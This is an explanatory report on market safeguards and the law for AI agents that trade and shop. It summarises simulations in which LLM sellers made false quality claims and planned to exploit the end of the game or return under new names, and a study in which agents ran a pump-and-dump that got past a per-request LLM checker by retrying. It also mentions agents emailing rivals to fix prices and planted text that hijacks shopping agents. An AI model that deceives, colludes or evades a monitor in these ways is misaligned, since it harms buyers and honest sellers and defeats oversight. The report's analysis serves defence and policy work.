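Safeguards can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, amid a worldwide fall in share prices, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds bought and sold like shares, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half the securities these funds held. Arbitrageurs normally buy a fund when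 it is cheaper than the securities it holds, but that morning they couldn't tell what many funds were worth, so prices fell until the funds' own price bands triggered trading halts. These delays can't explain everything, because the price of a large fund of Nasdaq-listed shares also swung wildly.

The rules for restarting trading after a pause also matter. In March 2020, some exchanges restarted trading in paused funds with an auction. If the first price was too extreme, the auction ran longer and allowed a wider range of prices. Trading in these funds was less likely to pause again within half an hour than trading in funds on an exchange without this rule.

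Pre-trade risk checks compare an order with preset limits before it reaches the exchange. NYSE counts the checks brokers added under the SEC's market access rule among recent improvements to US share trading. They are suited to catching failures that start inside one firm. In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of a trader's mistaken order but still let through far more than the trader had meant to sell. Checks also need to add up many small orders, as a working limit on Knight's total holdings would have done. No such check would have detected the 2010 loop, which ran across many firms.

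### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to end the race for speed. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second without showing them to anyone. It then makes all the trades at the one price where supply matches demand.

The London firm described earlier is offering 200 shares at £5.00 when news makes them worth £5.01 each. In a batch auction held every tenth of a second, the firm can cancel its offer at any time before the batch closes. A race winner's average lead of 79 microseconds would matter only if the news came just before that deadline, which would happen about one time in 1,270.

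Suppose the firm still fails to cancel and three snipers bid. Ignoring the exchange's minimum price step, the orders might be:

| Order | Shares | Price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sells | 200 | At least £5.000 |
| Sniper A buys | 200 | At most £5.006 |
| Sniper B buys | 200 | At most £5.008 |
| Sniper C buys | 200 | At most £5.009 |

At £5.007, B and C together want 400 shares, but only 200 are for sale. Between £5.008 and £5.009, only C still wants to buy, so the auction sets the price at the midpoint, £5.0085. C gains 30p, and the firm gets £1.70 more than it asked for. The snipers have to compete on price, so a faster cable is worth very little to them.

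One objection to auctions is that they make it less certain that trades in linked markets will happen together, as an arbitrageur needs when buying a future and selling the matching shares. If only one exchange switched to auctions, it could also lose customers who want to trade instantly, and the races would continue elsewhere. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, and sniping costs each investor too little to create much public pressure for change.

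Some exchanges have tried parts of the proposal to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions at fixed times. Since 2015, Cboe Europe has run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, but they start when matching orders arrive, and continuous trading carries on alongside them. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so it can update some prices before fast traders can exploit the old ones. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced its auctions, held every few seconds, with continuous trading. No large market has switched from continuous trading to the full proposal, so its benefits have only been estimated.

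### Making sellers stake money on their claims

Warrants might stop sellers from lying about their goods, which trading halts and auctions don't do. A warrant is a deposit that a seller loses if a claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds. All twenty agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

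Buyers learned a product's quality only after paying. The platform set these amounts:

| Quality | Cost to seller | Price | Value to buyer | Deposit if warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $4 | $8 | $12 | $8 |
| Low | $2 | $3 | $4 | $2 |

The seller's profit on each sale was

profit = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ × E(advertised quality),

where P is the price, C the cost and E the deposit. The last term, δ, is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warrant and 0 otherwise.

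Suppose a seller advertises a low-quality product as high quality. Without a warrant, the seller makes $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer loses $4. With a warrant, the buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim. The seller then forfeits an $8 deposit to the buyer, which leaves the seller with a $2 loss and the buyer $3 ahead. If buyers challenge a share p of false warrants, a seller who lies under a warrant makes 6 − 8p dollars on average. This is less than the honest $4 when p is above 1/4, so warrants can deter lying even if most buyers never check.

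The researchers ran each version of the market five times:

| Average per run | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales with false claims | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False claims fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. When the researchers asked sellers in the reputation-only market about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt the seller. Around 63% showed an intention to escape a bad record by returning under a new name. A warrant deters both tactics because the seller loses the deposit immediately.

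The researchers then sent sellers messages about financial trouble. With reputation alone, there were 7 to 10 false sales per run. With warrants, there were none when the message was about higher platform fees, one when it was about debt, and eight when it was about a price war, which is close to the 9.8 for that message without warrants. However, the platform's prices never changed, so the price war existed only in the messages. All these figures are well below the 46 false sales in the original market, perhaps because sellers under pressure could write to one another. It is therefore unclear how real financial trouble would affect sellers' honesty.

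A larger problem is that buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did. Bad ratings therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, which made reputation look weaker than it might be in a real market. Warrants were optional, so a purely selfish seller would have lied without one and kept the $6. The money at stake therefore can't fully explain why GPT-4o improved under warrants. Warrants should work better with choosier buyers. If buyers reject claims of high quality that come without a warrant, honest sellers have a reason to offer warrants, while dishonest sellers lose money whether they offer them or not.

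Warrants also do little for credence goods, because a buyer who can't judge a repair has no basis for a challenge.

### Acting on complaints

Often a marketplace sees only complaints. Some deceived buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule for this situation. It lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

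penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate that the marketplace forgives and c sets the overall severity. The term λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less and so catch fewer lies. The researchers set τ at 0.075 and λ at about 3.6.

If c is 1, an honest shop with complaints from 5% of buyers gets no penalty, while a shop with a perfect reputation and complaints from 15% of buyers loses 4.6 × 0.075 = 0.345, or about 1.7 stars out of five.

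In simulations with four models, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five other penalties. The rule also had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers, but the penalty alone hardly changed how much agents lied. Agents became more honest only when they also received a note, after their reputation fell, telling them to reconsider what they might have done to cause it. When the note stayed in an agent's memory, the share of the agent's added claims that were false fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

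A marketplace can send such a note, but a dishonest owner can keep it from the agent. The rule would then protect buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to sellers with bad reputations. A careful liar could also stay just under the 7.5% limit. The researchers calculated that this would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

Rivals could also use the rule to sabotage honest shops. An honest shop with a 5% complaint rate would go over the limit if 3% of its customers were fake accounts run by a rival and all of them complained.

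### Identifiers and payment mandates

One proposed defense against fake accounts is an agent identifier, which links an agent to a cryptographic key. The agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that a message is genuine and unaltered. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest adding signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller has completed 500 sales, and the seller could show that credential to buyers elsewhere, though they would still need to trust the marketplace.

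An identifier proves that the same key signed two messages, but not that the agent is honest, that it still runs on the same model or that its owner has no other identifiers. Some identifiers require no registration, so a fraudster can make nine as easily as one. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss proof of personhood, which would tie certain rights to a unique human, for instance through an iris scan or confirmation by other verified people. This would make a Sybil attack more expensive, but a fraudster could still pay to use other people's identities, and companies have legitimate reasons to run many agents.

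A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent's owner has allowed it to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is built around mandates. For example, a runner might sign a mandate allowing an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for up to $120 by Friday. If the agent tries to spend $300, the shop or payment company can see that the order breaks the limit and refuse it. If the purchase is disputed later, both sides have a record of what the runner approved.

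A valid mandate doesn't prove that the purchase was good. The payment will fit the $120 limit even if the shoes are fake or text the shop planted tricked the agent into choosing them. A signature also doesn't prove that the runner understood what the agent might do.

Few of these systems were well established in early 2026, according to Mao and colleagues. They found no widely adopted implementation of Google's protocol, and Ethereum's standard for agent identity was still a draft. Coinbase's x402, which lets a website answer an agent's request with a bill, had early users. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, was the most mature and was already in live use. Most agent orders on Forter's network still go through stores' ordinary web pages, so most of those stores probably never receive a mandate.

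### Manipulation spread over several agents

A signature or spending limit applies to one request, but a fraud may need many acceptable-looking requests from several agents. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, studied such fraud on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers assigned roles, including a wealthy trader told to launch a token, attract buyers and sell out, and a promoter told to help, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would manipulate a market on their own.

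In four of the eight runs, another language model checked every financial request and could allow it, flag it without stopping it, or block it. The checker saw the requesting agent's recent messages but not those of other agents. It classified 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious but blocked only 503 of them.

| What the checker suspected | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump (promoting an asset, then selling it) | 452 | 45.8% |
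| Exploiting a thin market | 509 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 11.2% |
| Trading with oneself to fake activity | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0% |

These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the same checker decided what was suspicious and what to block. But one case shows how a scheme can survive. The wealthy trader created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to build excitement. The promoter publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, while privately planning to sell. A small trader then bought about $4,000 worth. The checker blocked the organizers' first sales and, much later, four consecutive attempts by the wealthy trader to sell. It flagged the next attempt but didn't block it. By the end of that round, the wealthy trader's MOON balance had fallen to zero and its cash had risen by about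 $17,000.

A checker that judges each request separately gives a persistent agent many chances. If it blocks 80% of attempts at random, an agent that tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through. The checker could do better by remembering earlier blocks and connecting them with other agents' messages and holdings. Li and colleagues didn't test such a checker, so it is unclear how many more schemes it would stop or how many honest traders it would block.

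Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring in layers. Automated monitors would watch the whole market and immediately freeze suspicious agents or payments. Other programs would then gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This system would suit the speed of agent trading, but only if the monitors can see the whole market and rarely freeze honest agents.

### Separating or slowing agent markets

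Another way to limit damage is to restrict how agent markets connect to the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues call a market permeable if events inside it easily affect the world outside, and vice versa. They suggest that agents could have their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose each household can convert at most $50 a day into agent credits. If the credits crash, the household loses what it holds, but its agent can't immediately spend the rest of the household's savings trying to recover the loss.

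The separation can never be complete, because an agent that orders dinner has to pay a real restaurant. It is also hard to maintain, because a platform that limits conversion may lose customers to one that doesn't, so many firms would have to agree to it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials with a clear purpose, such as managing a campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles, but they don't report results from any.

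A market could also slow its agents down, for instance by completing trades only once a minute. That would give monitors time to react and remove most of the reward for speed. The delay would hardly matter to someone buying a sofa, but it could be a nuisance for an agent that needs a taxi or a burst of computing power.

### Rules without an exchange

An exchange can enforce its rules because it can refuse any order, but halting linked markets takes coordination. In March 2020, CME manually halted its index futures about a minute after each halt in share trading, once staff heard about it on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. Agents that shop across the open web have no common operator, so nobody could halt them all.

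The market rules that transfer most easily to AI agents are those a buyer can apply alone. A spending limit enforced by a payment company is a pre-trade risk check. A buyer's agent that waits a minute and compares offers is running its own small batch auction. The agent could also refuse large purchases from sellers that won't put down a deposit.

Warrants, complaint penalties and structured listings need a marketplace, but a single shopping site or app can introduce them on its own. However, a seller expelled from one marketplace can move to another unless the marketplaces share records. Marketplaces that earn fees from sellers may also be reluctant to punish their biggest sellers.

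Market-wide halts and monitoring are hardest to transfer because they require a view of many shops at once. The companies that run agents and process payments come closest to having that view. Because agent shopping is concentrated, the operators of a few agents could pause a large share of it if they spotted a scam or a runaway price. But a mistaken pause could make honest shops lose sales on their busiest day of the year, and some of these operators may earn money from advertisers, which would give them a conflict of interest. Sharing more data also carries risk, because a public record of every sale would help cartels as well as investigators.

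## Who is answerable in law when an agent cheats or colludes?

Nobody can sue or jail an AI agent, because the law doesn't treat software as a person. A victim has to hold a person or company responsible, often the agent's deployer, meaning whoever puts it to work. A shop that runs a sales agent is both its deployer and its principal, while someone who shops with a technology company's agent is only its principal. Many of the relevant laws depend on what somebody agreed to, knew or intended, which makes them harder to apply when programs handled all the communication.

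### Is a bargain between two programs binding?

In the United States, a contract made by electronic agents is usually binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions. A federal law from 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract just because electronic agents made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

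Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* argues that the legal frameworks for markets like Project Deal don't exist, and asks whether a short interview authorized each deal. US law has recognized for decades that programs can make contracts. It is harder to decide when a person is bound by what their agent did. The man whose agent bought him a second snowboard had let it choose purchases for him, so he would probably be bound. If an agent with a $100 limit spends $300, the answer may depend on whether the seller had reason to believe it could spend that much. A signed payment mandate would make this easier to settle.

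The 1999 act also lets people undo some of their own mistakes, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives them no chance to correct it. It has no matching rule for a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a bargain between programs that no human would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, did about 98% of the market making there. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which stopped posting orders. By 19 April, few orders were left.

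Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Quoine. Quoine's software valued their positions using the nearly empty order book, flagged a risk that they could not repay, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The trading firm B2C2's program normally based its prices on other traders' orders. Because there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, which would have brought about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although under its terms filled orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

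Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at either company knew about these trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

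Four of the five judges considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and that he meant to exploit this. The evidence showed that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts already existed.

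The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which wasn't a mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost the claim for breach of contract, though the court found that it hadn't held B2C2's bitcoin on trust.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have concluded after learning of the circumstances, and Boonen had recognized a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed a reversal only because it harmed no third party, such as someone who had since bought the bitcoin in good faith.

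Mance's approach gives the fairer result here, because no sensible buyer would pay 250 times the market price. It would be harder to apply to a price 20% too high, which could be an error or just a bad deal. The majority's rule is more predictable, but it favors a trader whose program profits from errors that nobody specifically foresaw.

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, and the engineers who trained it know nothing about a particular shop. However, the majority also considered what the person running the program knew, and that part of its reasoning is easier to apply to a shop owner. If an owner discovers that the shop's agent is selling $5 mugs for $1,250 to a malfunctioning buyer's agent, and leaves it on, that knowledge could count against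 the shop in disputes over later sales. An owner who deliberately avoided looking at the records would be no better off, because the court treats willful blindness as actual knowledge.

### Is it collusion if nobody agreed?

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even if they never reach a full agreement. Neither law stops a shop from watching a rival's public prices and deciding on its own not to undercut them.

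The classic reason, given by the law professor Donald Turner in 1962, is that a court couldn't easily tell such a shop what to do instead. The two lamp sellers both charge $11 because each expects the other to match a price cut. A judge could order them to ignore each other, which no sensible business can do, or set the price at $10, which would make the court a price regulator.

Using the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages would therefore probably break neither law. But people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan can be prosecuted. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to doing this in the US in 2015.

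When an agent emails a rival, as several did in the vending-machine tests, the emails are much better evidence of an agreement. The remaining question is whether the law attributes that agreement to the agents' owners. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for what the algorithm does. US courts hold companies responsible for employees who fix prices, even when the employees were told not to. Applying the same rule to software seems a natural step in a civil case, but criminal prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

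If the rival ignores the email, there is no agreement under Section 1. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act, because it treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. In Europe, staying silent can be risky. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, an online booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. If only an agency's software had read the message, a court would have to decide whether the agency knew.

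### RealPage and shared pricing software

The largest US case on pricing algorithms involved RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential data from those competitors, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data and to use software designed to align their prices. Rules in the software, called guardrails, allegedly tended to push rents above the competitive level.

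The RealPage arrangement is easier to fit into existing law than two programs that collude without communicating, because each landlord signed a contract with RealPage and supplied its data. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested a simple test, which was to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob can't legally collect every competitor's secret pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either.

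RealPage settled in November 2025, and the court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.

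Under its settlement with the US Justice Department, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A critic quoted in *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* (Common Dreams, 2025) called the deal a green light for algorithmic price fixing. The law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as usual (*RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*).

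WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval, and that the landlord Greystar had agreed to pay several states $7 million. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the court approved Greystar's separate federal settlement in March 2026. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a final consent judgment for another landlord, LivCor.

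The settlement binds only RealPage and doesn't decide whether its software was illegal. It focuses on secret data, which many pricing agents don't need, including those at German gas stations. In 2025, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software, because licensing it didn't by itself restrain competition among them.

### State laws, and the agent that emails a rival

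California's law on "common pricing algorithms", AB 325, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines these as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data, including public data, to influence a price. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model could therefore both be using a common pricing algorithm. The law prohibits this only if the algorithm is part of a conspiracy, or if somebody coerces another person to adopt its recommended price. The law doesn't affect a firm's own pricing tool, according to an analysis on the website of the law firm Paul Weiss.

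New York's law covers only rented homes but goes further. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents using software that performs a "coordinating function" has made an unlawful agreement. A tenant therefore wouldn't need to show that landlords had spoken to each other. RealPage is challenging the law in federal court and argues that a ban on advice violates the right to free speech, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

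Connecticut has a similar law, with penalties of up to $100,000 for individuals and $1 million for companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026). New Jersey became the fourth state to regulate rent algorithms in July 2026, and its ban takes effect in July 2027 (DLA Piper, *From rent to retail*, 2026).

These rules would probably apply to two sellers' agents as follows:

| Rule | The agents agree on prices by email | Each agent only reacts to public prices |
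|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Illegal if a court attributes the emails to the owners | Legal |
| EU Article 101 | Illegal, and a one-sided message about future prices may be enough | Legal |
| California's AB 325 | An additional violation if the sellers use a common pricing algorithm to carry out the plan | Legal unless somebody coerces another seller |
| New York's rent law | Illegal for landlords if the software coordinates their rents | Legal unless the software performs a coordinating function |
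| RealPage settlement | RealPage may not collect rivals' nonpublic data by email, but other firms aren't bound | RealPage may use public data |

The state laws mostly address software that several firms share. They add little when two separate agents negotiate a cartel, because ordinary antitrust law already covers that, and they don't clearly apply to separate agents that keep prices high without communicating.

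### Is it manipulation or fraud if no person intended it?

US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order goes through, so prosecutors have to prove that someone had that intent. In the first US criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for software that would work like a decoy.

A program can discover a trick that nobody asked it to use. Byrd's trading program learned to post misleading messages without being told to mislead anyone. If its owner never found out, criminal intent would be hard to prove. Wire fraud also requires an intent to defraud. But an owner who sees what the program is doing and keeps it running for profit would have a much weaker defense.

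Other laws require less than proof of intent. A US rule on commodity markets covers reckless as well as deliberate manipulation. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand, and regulators don't have to prove intent. A trader can defend such an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. The FTC can also act against a deceptive claim to consumers without proving an intent to deceive.

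Victims can sometimes recover money for a careless falsehood. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A shop whose agent invents a product feature could lose a similar case even if nobody at the shop committed fraud.

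Some legal scholars want to extend this approach. In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI programs as risky agents without intentions and argued that the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behavior. A California law that took effect in January 2026 moves toward this by stopping anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

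Financial regulators already place duties on deployers. British regulators fined Citigroup for ineffective controls on algorithmic trading, even though the huge order at issue was a trader's mistake. A similar duty for shopping and sales agents could require testing, price limits and regular checks of what the agent tells customers. Deciding which precautions are reasonable is difficult, because a bank can employ a team to test its software but a florist who rents a sales agent for $20 a month can't.

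### Who pays when a shopping agent is deceived?

For a shopper, the payment method often matters more than fraud law. The table shows how US credit card rules would probably apply to four mishaps.

| What happened | Cardholder's position |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the card number | Federal law limits the loss to $50 |
| The agent pays a fake shop and nothing arrives | The cardholder can dispute the charge as a billing error |
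| The agent buys a second snowboard from an honest shop | No special protection, so a refund depends on the shop's return policy |
| Text planted by a scammer makes the agent exceed its limit | Unclear, because the cardholder gave the agent access but didn't approve the amount |

When a scammer takes over a customer's agent, liability for the payments depends on whether they count as unauthorized. Under the US rules for debit cards and electronic transfers, customers who give someone access to their account are generally liable for that person's payments, even those that exceed what they allowed, until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and coworkers in mind. If it also applies to agents, a customer who gave an agent access to an account could bear the whole loss from a scammer's takeover.

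In the UK, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on most purchases that cost over £100 and up to £30,000. This protection can fail if the payment goes through another company, as it might when an agent's operator handles the purchase. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many victims of bank transfer scams, up to £85,000. Those rules were written for cases in which the fraudster deceived the customer, so a bank could dispute a claim in which only the agent was fooled.

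In September 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned that agent shopping was advancing faster than consumer protections (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They said customers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to contact if something goes wrong. They also warned that agents may type card details directly into websites or steer users toward payment methods with weaker protections.

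The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction. They also want more transparency about how agents decide, safeguards for customers' data, and a free choice of services for shoppers and merchants. These proposals would help a bank investigate a dispute but wouldn't determine who bears the loss. Banks have a stake in that question because they often pay the refunds.

In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair. Banks have already detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Industry leaders quoted in Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) said that banks hadn't built their fraud and identity checks for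 software that acts as the customer.

Consumer authorities say existing law covers AI. In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases over deceptive AI schemes and claims, and said there was no AI exemption from the law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed in 2023 that developers and deployers should be accountable for what their AI systems tell consumers. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. The threat of such fines gives legitimate companies a strong reason to control their agents, but it does little against a fake shop that disappears within a week, so the shopper still depends on the card company or bank.

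### Should deployers pay without proof of fault?

Under strict liability, a deployer would pay for harm its agent caused even if the deployer had taken reasonable care. The main argument for this rule is that the deployer chooses the agent, profits from it and can most easily add safeguards.

Suppose that checking a shop's web address costs an agent's operator 5 cents per purchase and prevents a 1-in-2,000 chance of a customer losing $200. The check avoids an average loss of 10 cents, so it is worth making. If customers must prove that the operator was careless, and only one victim in five can do so, an operator that skips the check expects to pay 2 cents per purchase in compensation and so saves 3 cents. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full 10 cents if every victim claimed, so it would make the check.

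One argument against strict liability is that the deployer may not be the party best able to prevent the harm. The model's developer can more easily fix a flaw in the model, and a scammer who plants instructions for the agent is more to blame than either. A large operator can buy insurance and negotiate with the developer, but a small shop may have to accept standard terms that leave it with the whole risk. Some shops would stop using agents, even ones that save customers money. Buyers might also take less care if someone else always covered their losses.

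A shop can check what its agent says about its own goods, and an operator can enforce a spending limit, so holding them strictly liable for failures seems reasonable. Strict liability fits tacit collusion badly, because a court would first have to decide what the price should have been, which is the problem Turner described.

The EU is extending strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. The new rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so they won't help someone whose agent overpaid. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI under ordinary fault rules.

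### Proof when the logs are private

A victim usually sees only the result, such as a high rent or a false email, because somebody else holds the agent's instructions, messages and reasoning. A California State Assembly analysis of an early draft of AB 325 noted that algorithmic price fixing is even harder to detect than the older kind, and harder still to prove in court.

AB 325 makes it easier to start a case. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's letter to gasoline sellers, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), quotes the new rule, under which a complaint needs facts that make a conspiracy plausible but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. For example, drivers who notice that several gas stations adopted the same software and raised their prices together might get far enough to demand the stations' records. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic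 Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the easier standard applies in federal court. The easier standard could also expose honest sellers to expensive lawsuits, because prices often rise together when costs do.

Access to records helps only if somebody kept them, and a deployer that expects lawsuits may prefer to store as little as possible. Under the EU's new product rules, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A similar presumption for agents would remove the advantage of deleting logs, but it would also be harsh on a small shop that never had access to its supplier's records.

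*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, points out that payment systems give the same result for the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this. But an agent built on a language model may make a different purchase when it is rerun with the same messages, so a single rerun can't prove why it made the first one.

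But software is easier to examine than a person in that investigators can repeat the same test many times. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing algorithms that reward or punish rivals to keep prices high, even if the algorithms never communicate with those rivals. To enforce such a ban, investigators could run simulations in which a rival cuts its price and record how often the agent retaliates. For a fair test, they would need the same model version, instructions and saved memory that the seller had used. The seller may have its instructions on file, but only the developer can keep a retired model available.
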